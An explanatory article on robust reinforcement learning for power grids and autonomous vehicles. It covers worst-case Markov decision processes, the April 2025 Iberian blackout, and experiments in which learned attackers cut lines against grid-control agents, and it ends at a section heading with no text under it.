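# Safety arguments for robust reinforcement learning in power grids and autonomous vehicles

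## What does it mean for a learned controller to be robust, and why would safety depend on it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to a high total score. Engineers are testing controllers trained this way for power grids, where an action might switch a line or change a power station's output, and such controllers already help to drive some cars. Most of the training takes place in simulators, because the program's mistakes could cause blackouts or crashes if it learned on real grids or roads.

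Robust reinforcement learning aims for controllers that perform strongly after they leave the simulator, "even when the deployed environment deviates from the nominal one" (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some deviations are accidental, such as an unusual storm or a road layout that the simulator lacked, and others are the work of an adversary. The safety argument for robustness is that power grids and autonomous vehicles will face both kinds, and that a controller's errors in these systems can injure people or cut off power. Judging that argument requires knowing what the training optimises.

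### The loop and the average

A reinforcement learning controller interacts with its environment in a loop, which Sutton and Barto describe in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the controller receives the environment's current state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. On a power grid, the state might list the power flowing through every line, the demand in each district and the output of each generator. The reward might be the negative of the operating cost, minus a heavy penalty for every customer cut off. For a car, the state would cover the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the actions would be steering and braking, and the reward would combine progress along the route with penalties for collisions.

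This loop is formally called a Markov decision process. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define it using five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r$, transition probabilities $P$, and a distribution over starting states. $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A grid's state therefore has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as how hot a line has become.

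A policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. In current systems it is usually a neural network. A policy together with a set of transition probabilities yields an expected return:

$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on without end. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the courses that events could take, each weighted by its probability under $\pi$ and $P$. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average:

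$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi, P)$$

There is one $P$ in this formula, and in practice it is the simulator's.

### A line near its limit

An invented example shows how much can hang on that. Suppose a controller has to decide whether to run a transmission line near its limit. Doing so brings in cheap power and pays 10, unless a fault occurs, in which case the overload costs 500. The alternative is to redispatch, which means telling generators on one side of the line to produce less and generators on the other side to produce more. That relieves the line and pays a sure 4. If $p$ is the probability of a fault, the risky action pays on average

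$$10(1-p) - 500p = 10 - 510p$$

At a fault rate of 1% this comes to 4.9, so the risky action is better. At 3% it comes to −5.3, so redispatching is much better. The two actions are equally good when $10 - 510p = 4$, which is a fault rate of about 1.2%.

Suppose we train the controller in a simulator with a fault rate of 1% and connect it to a line where the true rate is 3%. The controller runs the line near its limit every time. It estimates that it earns an average of 4.9 per decision, but it actually loses 5.3. More training in the same simulator only brings the estimate closer to 4.9, and more tests there only confirm the choice. If the policy stays fixed after training, as is common, the controller keeps running the line near its limit even after repeated faults. A learned controller can therefore be confidently wrong, because its calculation is correct for the simulated line but not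 for the real one.

The simulator can have the wrong fault rate even when engineers are careful. Suppose they have records of 100 comparable decisions on a line with a true fault rate of 3%. There is about a 19% chance that those records contain one fault or none. An engineer who copied the observed frequency into the simulator would then set the rate at 1% or zero, and the controller would learn the wrong action.

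Two decades ago, Nilim and El Ghaoui made the general point in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal solutions to Markov decision problems are often very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people estimate badly in many practical problems. Grand-Clément is a little more guarded, saying that the return depends on the estimates in a complicated way, so it is unclear whether a policy that does well on the estimated probabilities will do well on others, even close ones. The guarded version seems right, because if redispatching had earned a reward of 6 and the fault rate had been anywhere above 1%, the error in the simulator would have changed nothing.

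### The worst case

The robust alternative drops the single $P$. In its place stands an uncertainty set, written $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every set of transition probabilities that the designers regard as plausible. One simple way to build it is to put an interval around each estimated probability and to make the interval wider where there are fewer observations. The controller's task then becomes

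$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

Grand-Clément explains this as a game. The designer picks a policy, then an opponent, often called "Nature", picks the probabilities from the set that give that policy the lowest return. An optimal policy has the highest guaranteed return against this opponent. Robust dynamic programming can compute such a policy for small problems of a suitable form.

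In the line example, suppose the uncertainty set for the fault rate runs from 0.5% to 3%. The worst case is −5.3 for the risky action and 4 for redispatching, so the robust controller redispatches. If the true rate is 1%, this choice loses an average of 0.9 per decision compared with the risky action. If the true rate is 3%, it gains an average of 9.3. The tradeoff is good with these numbers, but it would be poor if a fault did less damage or redispatching yielded less.

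This example shows two limitations of the idea. With a set from 0.5% to 1.1%, the risky action has a worst case of about 4.4, so a robust controller would run the line near its limit, just as the ordinary one does. If the true rate is 3%, it lies outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds. Someone has to choose the set, because the mathematics does not determine it.

The other limit is that the worst case is still an average. A controller with a guarantee over the range up to 1.1% allows, by design, a loss of 500 in as many as one decision out of ninety. If 500 stands for a blackout, an engineer may want to cap how often blackouts happen, whatever the average loss is. So robustness as the formula defines it overlaps with safety in the everyday sense but isn't the same thing.

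A controller that plans for the worst case can still become less cautious as it learns, though. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, but the controller doesn't know which is which. In the worst case, a policy that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random every time, which earns half of the possible reward. A policy with memory chooses at random once, then repeats the action if it worked or switches if it didn't, and earns the full reward in every later round. On a real power line, this would be slow, because telling a 1% chance of a fault from a 3% chance takes a great many decisions, and the faults themselves are the evidence.

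### Accident and design

"Nature" in the game is only a figure of speech, because a storm does not look for the controller's weak spot the way an attacker does. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes natural uncertainty from deliberate attack, and notes that many methods meant for natural uncertainty still train against an artificial attacker as a stand-in.

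If faults come from lightning, a long record is enough to estimate the region's fault rate. But a person who can cause a fault can wait until the controller is running the line near its limit. The probability of a fault at that moment may then rise towards 1, and the expected payoff towards −500. Nobody could have predicted this from the lightning record, because past frequencies are poor evidence of what a person intends to do.

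Disturbances of either origin can enter the loop at several places:

- Observations: what reaches the policy differs from the physical state, because a sensor has drifted or because somebody has altered its readings.
- Actions: the machinery carries out something other than the command that the policy issued, through wear or through tampering.
- Dynamics: the same action in the same state now has different consequences, as when a road ices over or another driver deliberately cuts in.
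- Training data: the experience behind the policy was unrepresentative from the start, because it lacked a winter or because an attacker planted false rewards in it.

A distributional shift can be hard for a controller to detect from its own observations. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so checking only the image statistics would reveal no change, even though every image is now wrong. The change may become detectable only when the robot moves and the image shows movement in the opposite direction.

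### How this became a safety topic

Control engineers worried about uncertain models long before anyone spoke of AI safety. People usually trace the version of this worry now called AI safety to two origins.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems about accidents, including "robustness to distributional shift". Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets after deployment. They distinguished this problem from those in which the designers specify the wrong objective. Under distributional shift, the objective may be correct, but the system still acts badly because its experience was too narrow. In one of their examples, an autonomous agent is confident, but mistaken, that a region lacks power, and it overloads the grid by sending more. They wanted a system in unfamiliar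 conditions to perform well often and to know when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. They did not include malicious attackers in the five problems, but mentioned them near the end of the paper, under "security", as a related problem.

A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Every world had a reward that the program could see and a hidden performance score that expressed what the designers really wanted. They called it a specification problem when the two differed, and a robustness problem when the two were identical but the program could still fail. Robustness problems now included adversaries as well as distribution shift.

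Leike and colleagues tested distribution shift with a lake of lava that had a bridge across it. They trained two standard learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on one layout, then moved the bridge by a single cell. The programs gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, so a successful crossing would have scored well above zero. A2C averaged −78.5 and Rainbow −72.5. In some runs the program went straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The result is less damning than it sounds, because the programs had only ever seen one lake, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that training on many layouts would have made the test much easier. But it does show that a good score from narrow training is little evidence that a program will cope with changed conditions.

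The adversarial test hid a reward in one of two boxes, with a foe that predicted the program's next choice and put the reward in the other box. A2C learned the right response, which is to choose at random. Rainbow instead walked into a wall and relied on the random moves built into its training to push it left or right. This strategy stopped working as the training schedule reduced those random moves almost to nothing.

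Leike and colleagues also gave a reason to rank robustness below the problem of wrong objectives. A more robust program collects more reward, so any learning program has an incentive to become robust, while a faulty objective gives it no incentive to correct the objective. This is partly right, but the incentive works only through reward that the program receives. A controller that never meets a change in training, such as a moved bridge, gets no reward for being ready for it. It could learn after deployment, but on a power grid that would mean learning from a blackout.

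### The argument and its evidence

Put as a series of premises, the safety argument runs like this:

1. The conditions that a learned controller meets in service will differ from those of its training.
2. High average performance in training does not bound the controller's errors in those other conditions.
3. In power grids and vehicles such errors are costly, and they unfold quickly.
4. Adversaries will look for the conditions that produce them.
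5. Therefore designers must build robustness in and show that it is there, and may not infer it from good average performance.

Accidents alone would justify requiring robustness. Someone who doubts that anybody will attack a grid controller can therefore reject premise 4 and still conclude that the controller needs to be robust, though in a weaker sense.

Conditions in service will differ from those in the simulator where a controller was trained, since no simulator includes every storm. The important question is how much and how often they differ, which can be answered only with records from service, such as outage logs, crash reports and measured fault rates. Experiments in simulation can't answer it because the experimenter decides how much to change the conditions.

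Part of the claim about average performance follows from logic, because a high $R(\pi, P)$ for one $P$ does not guarantee any minimum return for another. The transmission line example shows that a change of two percentage points can be enough to make a controller perform badly. But one constructed example does not show that controllers for real tasks are so brittle. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says only that a policy "might fail catastrophically" after small changes, so experiments are needed to test whether real controllers do.

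The broadest recent comparison comes from *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained six standard and fourteen robust algorithms on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control, froze the resulting policies, and tested them under 220 different disturbances. Both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew. The robust methods stayed ahead throughout, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where fixed reference scores mark 0 and 100. When the researchers combined several kinds of disturbance on two tasks, even the strongest methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

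One result from the same benchmark bears on premise 2 more directly than any average. Two policies learned to open a drawer with a robot arm and did it equally well, so task performance alone would not have distinguished them. But one kept the strain on the arm's joints within the allowed budget in 84% of its attempts, while the other never stayed within it.

The benchmark contains no power grids, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to them. Wibowo and colleagues argue for caution in general, because strong performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another. In the experiments they reviewed and ran, no single method performed best under every kind of shift. None of the studies they selected had tested a change in how the system observes its surroundings, which is an obvious concern for a car.

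Machine learning research cannot establish how fast a failure spreads through a grid or road system, or how much damage it does. That evidence comes from investigations of blackouts and crashes. Most large blackouts so far involved no learned controller, so they cannot show that one would have caused the failure or failed to stop it. Experiments in simulation show a learned controller's errors but not the actual damage those errors would do. Only incidents in deployed systems with learned parts, which at present mostly means automated cars, can show both, and even then an investigator has to work out whether the learned part was to blame.

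Premise 4 combines the claim that a controller can be deceived with the claim that someone will try to deceive it. Laboratory attacks can show the first. The second depends on attackers' motives, access and easier alternatives, so it has to be judged by what attackers of grids and vehicles have actually done, however many attacks on simulated controllers succeed.

In the conclusion, "build in" covers training against disturbances, but also a separate safeguard that overrules the controller, or a rule that hands control back to a person in unfamiliar conditions. Which of these works best is an engineering question that the premises don't settle. The requirement to "show" robustness is stricter. A bare statement that a controller "is robust" means very little on this account, so the developer has to name the disturbances, their size and the part of the loop where they enter, and claim robustness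 only within those limits.

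## What do large blackouts show about failures nobody planned for?

A developer can name only the disturbances that somebody has thought of. Grid operators faced this problem long before anyone proposed learned controllers, and investigators have documented in detail what happened when operators met disturbances their plans didn't cover. The fullest recent account is of the blackout on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in under 90 seconds.

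### What grid operators have to control

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so operators have to keep supply equal to demand from second to second. If supply falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value (50 Hz in Europe). Operators also have to keep the current in each line low enough that the line doesn't overheat and sag, and keep the voltage across the whole network within a narrow band, because voltage outside that band can damage equipment or stop it from working.

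The blackout in Spain was a voltage failure. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the coils and capacitors attached to it without doing useful work. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Absorbing it lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so a power station in the north can do little about the voltage in the south.

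A transmission line acts as a coil and a capacitor at once. The reactive power that it absorbs is roughly

$$Q_{\text{line}} = X I^2 - B V^2$$

where $I$ is the current, $V$ is the voltage, and $X$ and $B$ are fixed properties of the line. A busy line absorbs reactive power and pulls the voltage down. A lightly loaded line produces reactive power and pushes the voltage up. So the voltage can climb to a dangerous level because too little power is flowing.

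Operators guard against equipment failure with the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. They simulate each loss, and if one would push the rest of the grid past its limits, they change the power flows beforehand. They seldom go much further, because the number of cases grows too quickly. A grid with 1,000 major components has 1,000 single losses to check, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

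In a cascading failure, one loss causes the next. Relays are protective devices that automatically disconnect equipment when its current or voltage leaves a set range. This saves the equipment, but it can push equipment that is still connected out of range, triggering another relay. These steps can follow one another very quickly. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator Red Eléctrica (REE), lists six successive disconnections within 650 milliseconds.

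### The repairs that raised the voltage

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that midday, most of it in the south-west. Only ten conventional power stations were continuously adjusting their reactive power to steady the voltage, according to Bialek. That was fewer than usual, and few of the ten were near the solar plants.

At 12:03 the power and voltage on the Iberian grid began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and this lasted about five minutes. REE traced the oscillation to a single solar plant and thought the likely cause was a fault in the plant's internal controls. A slower oscillation began at 12:19. For about three minutes, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe.

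REE's operators responded with a protocol they shared with their French counterparts. They reconnected ten transmission lines and reduced exports. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down. These measures damped the oscillations but left the voltage higher, because the same power was now spread over more lines, less of it was flowing north, and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power.

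The voltage was still within its limits at this stage. The operators recognised that they had fewer options left, and they asked for another gas-fired power station in the south to be started. Starting it would take an hour and a half, and the blackout came about ten minutes after the request.

### Eighty-four seconds

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate, under two leaders from countries that the blackout had not touched. The panel's own summary, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and Bialek's account give the following sequence:

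| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units drop another 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation goes with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
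| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding starts. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France have all disconnected. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current cable, disconnects and the system collapses. |

The three large losses total 2,010 MW, or about 8% of the Spanish demand reported for that time by the trade publication Digital Substation. They did so much damage because the plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) give an example with a typical setting, where a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of real power. A 500 MW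 drop in output then removes about 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) of absorption.

The disconnection near Granada instantly removed another 165 Mvar. REE measured the voltage on the adjoining grid at just below 418 kilovolts (kV) before the disconnection and 424 kV after it. The lost generation also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further. Each disconnection therefore made neighbouring plants more likely to disconnect too.

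Until 12:33:18 the voltage on the Spanish transmission grid stayed below its upper limit of 435 kV, so most of these plants should have stayed connected. Investigators found that some relays were set to disconnect plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and others acted without the delay needed to keep plants connected through a brief spike. Some relays measured the voltage inside the plant, behind a transformer, where it can be higher than on the grid. The panel could not establish a cause for most of the disconnections in the 928 MW group.

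The equipment that should have brought the voltage down did too little. Spain had connected about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity by 12:32, and staff had to switch the rest by hand, which took longer than the cascade did. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel also found several large conventional generators met their required reactive output less than 75% of the time. Spanish rules set no penalty for falling short. In Portugal, where renewable plants above 1 MW help to control the voltage, no plant disconnected until the Spanish cascade was under way.

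About 55 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The panel called the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

### A defence built for a different failure

Load shedding is a grid's last automatic defence. When a shortage of generation lowers the frequency, relays cut off blocks of demand until supply and demand match again. In Spain the first block, about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric stations, disconnects at 49.5 Hz, and ordinary customers follow from 49 Hz. The panel found that the scheme worked as designed on 28 April. It could not stop the collapse because high voltage was causing plants to disconnect, and the frequency was falling only as a result.

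Load shedding pushed the voltage higher because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried less current. Bialek and REE both describe this effect, and the panel's diagram of causes includes the lost absorption. But Bialek reports that, according to the later investigation, blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. Overvoltage was already widespread when the load shedding began, so this defence did not cause the collapse.

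In reinforcement learning terms, load shedding is a policy with one observation, the frequency, and one action, disconnecting customers. Engineers wrote it by hand for emergencies in which the frequency falls because customers are drawing too much power. On 28 April the frequency fell for a different reason, and disconnecting customers made one of the two problems worse.

The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada shows how much the right action depends on the type of failure. On 14 August, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't realise this for more than an hour. Meanwhile, several high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, which pushed their power onto the remaining lines. Relays then disconnected those lines too, and about 50 million people lost power. The US–Canadian task force that investigated concluded that cutting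 off about 1,500 MW of demand (load shedding) around Cleveland and Akron in time could have averted the blackout. But on the Spanish grid in 2025, where the lines were carrying too little power, load shedding raised the voltage further.

Operators in Ohio had more than an hour to act but didn't know anything was wrong. Operators in Spain could see the oscillations and the rising voltage, but had less than half a minute to act once plants began to disconnect.

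### Could anyone have foreseen it?

REE describes the blackout as a convergence of factors "that go beyond the N-1 criterion". It lists eighteen circumstances and numbers them up to N-12, as if twelve components had failed. But REE itself explains that each disconnection raised the voltage and so brought about the next, and failures that cause one another are far more likely to occur together than independent ones. The numbering makes the event sound almost impossible because it leaves out this dependence. If twelve failures were independent and each had a 1% chance of happening on a given day, they would all coincide about once in $10^{24}$ days.

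Standard N-1 checks were also poorly suited to finding the danger. Albustami and Taha note that these checks compute the flows and voltages on the transmission grid after it has settled, and leave out the settings of overvoltage relays inside power plants. Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed the operators' N-1 calculations that morning. A grid can therefore meet the N-1 criterion and still be close to a cascade.

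There were warnings before the Iberian blackout. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, by Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, describes voltage instability in the preceding week and on the morning itself. Shortly after 11:00 that day, the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations and two railway transformers near Zaragoza disconnected. REE calls this a possible prelude, but maintains that at noon there were no signs that could have predicted what followed. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) takes the harder view that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". It notes that REE had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

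REE and its critics both have an interest in this dispute. The Spanish utilities' association Aelec blames REE for failing to arrange enough voltage control, and in April 2026 the Spanish competition authority opened investigations into both REE and the large power companies. But the UKERC reading fits the evidence better. Engineers knew about oscillations, lightly loaded lines and plants that did not respond to voltage changes, but had not worked out what these could do together within a minute and a half.

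### What carries over to learned controllers

No learned controller caused either blackout. The Spanish solar plants followed a fixed formula, the relays compared measurements with thresholds, and people switched the lines and reactors. The blackouts are evidence that operating conditions can differ from those designers prepared for, and that errors on a grid can quickly do serious harm, but they are not evidence that a neural network would do worse than the rules it replaced.

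A simulator can leave combinations of failures unexamined, just as an N-1 check can. If engineers trained a controller on thousands of simulated emergencies in which falling frequency always came from a simple shortage of generation, the controller would probably learn to shed load, because that would earn the highest reward every time. To learn any other response, it would need a simulator that included the overvoltage relays inside the plants, with their actual and sometimes incorrect settings. Spain's operators did not have complete information about those settings, or about the many rooftop solar panels that also disconnected.

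The speed of the cascade also limits how much it helps for a controller to hand over to a person. In Spain, the collapse came 27 seconds after the disconnection near Granada, and nobody could have diagnosed a new type of failure in that time. A handover could have helped only in the preceding half hour, when the voltage was still within limits and so an ordinary alarm would not have sounded.

Much else about the Iberian blackout has no counterpart in machine learning. Spain had no penalties for generators that neglected voltage control, and its regulators were slow to change the rules. Training a controller better would not have fixed either problem. Engineers could also find the flaw in the renewable plants' rule by reading it, because the formula for reactive power did not contain the voltage. Nobody can read a neural network with millions of parameters this way, so a similar flaw in a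 learned controller would be harder to find before an accident.

### The case for faster automatic control

The same events also support an argument for more automation. According to the panel's report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and only automatic devices could have limited the voltage rise. France can connect about half of its shunt reactors automatically when the voltage climbs quickly. The panel recommended that other operators do the same, and its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

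Albustami and Taha tested a faster method. Their program predicts which overvoltage relays would trigger disconnections after a given event, then looks for the cheapest rapid change in reactive power that would prevent them all. On four benchmark grids, it prevented the disconnections in every case where it calculated that prevention was feasible. On a larger simulated grid with 2,000 nodes, it detected the event that started an Iberian-style cascade.

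This is good evidence for fast voltage control, but it doesn't favour learned controllers. Albustami and Taha's program calculates its answer from an explicit model of the grid, and an automatic reactor needs little more than a voltage threshold and a timer. Automatic equipment also contributed to the trouble on 28 April, since the first oscillation came from a solar plant's controls and the cascade consisted of relays acting automatically. A learned controller could have acted within 38 seconds, but its training would have determined whether it absorbed reactive power or shed load. Experiments on simulated grids are the only safe way to test how such controllers behave in emergencies.

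## How do learned grid controllers cope when lines fail or are cut on purpose?

Most learned controllers for transmission grids deal with congestion, where some lines carry too much current while others have spare capacity. Operators usually relieve congestion by redispatching generators, which costs money, whereas rearranging the network costs almost nothing. An operator can switch off a line, so that its power takes other routes, or split a substation in two. Inside a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars called busbars. The substation works as a single junction when they all share one busbar, but the operator can spread them over two busbars to create two junctions, which changes how power flows through the surrounding lines.

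Choosing among the possible arrangements is difficult because there are so many. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) counted about $1.88 \times 10^{21}$ for a simulated grid with only 36 substations and 59 lines. Conventional optimisation methods work poorly at this scale, and operators often rely on experience instead, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025). A trained neural network can answer quickly because the slow trial and error took place during training.

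### From competition to control room

The French grid operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to draw researchers to this problem. Competitors submit a controller, called an agent, that runs in Grid2Op, RTE's open-source grid simulator. At each step, which covers five simulated minutes, the agent receives data such as line loadings, demand and generator output, and may change the network or the generators. If a line stays overloaded for several steps, the simulator disconnects it, which can set off a cascade. A run ends with a blackout or after a fixed period, typically three days to four weeks.

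Real grids have many control points, and often no single controller can observe them all. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) worked with grid operators to build a benchmark in which several learned controllers each manage part of a grid. Current methods struggled with it, partly because the controllers had to coordinate with incomplete information.

The European research project AI4REALNET, which runs from 2023 to 2027 and includes RTE, is developing such agents mainly as advisers. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes the intended routine. When a human dispatcher watching the grid sees that it needs an intervention, the agent recommends one, with its predicted effect and a confidence estimate. The dispatcher then accepts it, asks for more information or looks for another option. In *AINETUS*,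 Bessa, the project's coordinator, scheduled the software's integration on a virtual machine at RTE for April 2026, as a stage of testing rather than live operation. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues built a similar adviser from the agent that won the 2022 competition, and judged that there was "still a long way to a real control room".

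Other kinds of AI have got further. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes a tool at the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid. It predicts how much control energy (the power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand) the grid will soon need, and picks the cheapest offers. At first the tool only gave advice, and the control room hardly used it. Between January and May 2025, a team changed it to activate the control energy automatically while operators keep an overview. Steiner doesn't describe the tool as reinforcement learning, so its success is little evidence about learned policies, but it shows that a control room can go from advice to automatic action within months.

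Researchers also train neural networks to speed up power-flow calculations. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) reviews a competition on this task. Such a network can give a controller a wrong number, but it doesn't choose actions.

### An attacker that learns which line to cut

Pan and colleagues ran the main experiment on deliberate line cuts five years ago. They took several of the strongest agents from the 2020 competitions, including two winners (the KAIST and PARL agents), and trained a second program to make them fail.

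The attacking program was also trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the negative of the agent's, so it was highest when a blackout came early. The program received the state of the grid and, once every 50 steps (a little over four hours), could cut one line from a list of about a sixth of the grid's lines. It could not alter the agent's readings or commands. For comparison, Pan and colleagues also ran a program that chose the line at random.

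They used a standard test grid with 14 buses (connection points, here one per substation) and parts of a larger standard grid with 118. The larger experiments carry the label "118-bus", but the parts they used had only 36 substations and 59 lines. A full run lasted 864 steps, or three days. This table gives the average number of steps before a blackout:

| | KAIST agent, 14-bus grid | KAIST agent, larger grid | PARL agent, larger grid |
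|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random cuts | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Learned attacker | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The two agents ran in different versions of the larger grid, so their results can't be compared directly.

Random line cuts alone caused most of the drop in how long the agents kept the power on. On the larger grid, the KAIST agent normally lasted about two and a half days, but only four and a half hours under random cuts. The learned attacker shortened that by less than two more hours, to an average of 35 steps. The attacker's skill mattered more against the PARL agent, which lasted almost nine hours under random cuts but only 35 minutes, or 7 steps, under the learned attacker. Both averages are shorter than the 50 steps between cuts, so a single cut was usually enough to cause a blackout.

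The experiment is more relevant to accidents than its title suggests, because the program cut lines at random. The PARL agent's result is also surprising, because *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) lists the competition the agent won as a robustness track.

The attacks also worked on agents the attacker had not trained against. The NANYANG agent, which came third in one of the 2020 competitions, normally lasted 451 steps. It lasted 186 steps against an attacker trained on it, and only 98 against an attacker trained on the KAIST agent. An attacker trained only on a weak baseline agent was much less effective, and the KAIST agent lasted 444 steps against it.

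Pan and colleagues attribute this to the grid's physics. To beat a strong agent, an attacker has to learn which lines are critical, and these are the same whichever agent controls the grid. If they are right, keeping an agent's code secret gives little protection, since an attacker can practise on any other strong agent.

They also observed that the agent with the better undisturbed score was more fragile. Without line cuts, the KAIST agent scored 47.9 and the NANYANG agent 2.7, on a scale where doing nothing on an undisturbed grid scores 0 and perfect operation scores 100. Under the attacker trained on the KAIST agent, the KAIST agent scored −81.7 and the NANYANG agent −64.9, but this comparison is unfair because the attacker had not been trained on the NANYANG agent. Under the attacker trained on the weak baseline, which is a more neutral test, the KAIST agent scored lower (−23.1 against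 −6.8) but kept the grid running slightly longer (444 steps against 409).

An operator who chose between these two agents by their scores on an undisturbed grid would have learned little about which one would cope better with a lost line. This supports the premise that good average performance in training conditions does not bound a controller's errors in other conditions, though two agents are too few to show that high scorers are generally brittle.

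### Training against the attacker

Pan and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which means training a policy while an adversary disturbs it. They trained the KAIST agent normally for 100 rounds and then for another 100 while an attacker cut lines. The attacker itself stayed fixed. The average numbers of steps before a blackout were:

| Cuts during training | Tested without cuts | Tested with random cuts | Tested with learned attacker |
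|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 333 |

The figures for the untrained defence differ a little from those in the earlier table because they come from separate test runs.

Training with the learned attacker raised the agent's survival time under attack from less than four hours to more than a day. The agent also did better in the ten test scenarios without line cuts, where it had no blackouts and its score rose from 41.2 to 56.3.

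That improvement is unexpected, since training for the worst case usually reduces performance under normal conditions, as it did in the transmission line example. The likely reason is that the original KAIST agent was still some way from the best possible policy, and training on hard cases also improved its performance on ordinary days. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because the agent trained with random cuts barely improved on the undisturbed grid.

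Training with random line cuts also prepared the agent poorly for the learned attacker. The agent survived only 24 steps, no better than without that training and possibly worse. A developer who tests an agent only with random outages could easily miss this weakness.

The grid still blacked out in the attacked runs despite the defence, since 333 steps is well under half of the full 864. Pan and colleagues also trained and tested the agent with the same attacker, so a new attacker trained against the improved agent might find other lines to cut. They left repeated rounds of attack and defence to later work. Their results therefore show an improvement against one attacker but don't establish that the agent would withstand others.

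### False readings instead of cut lines

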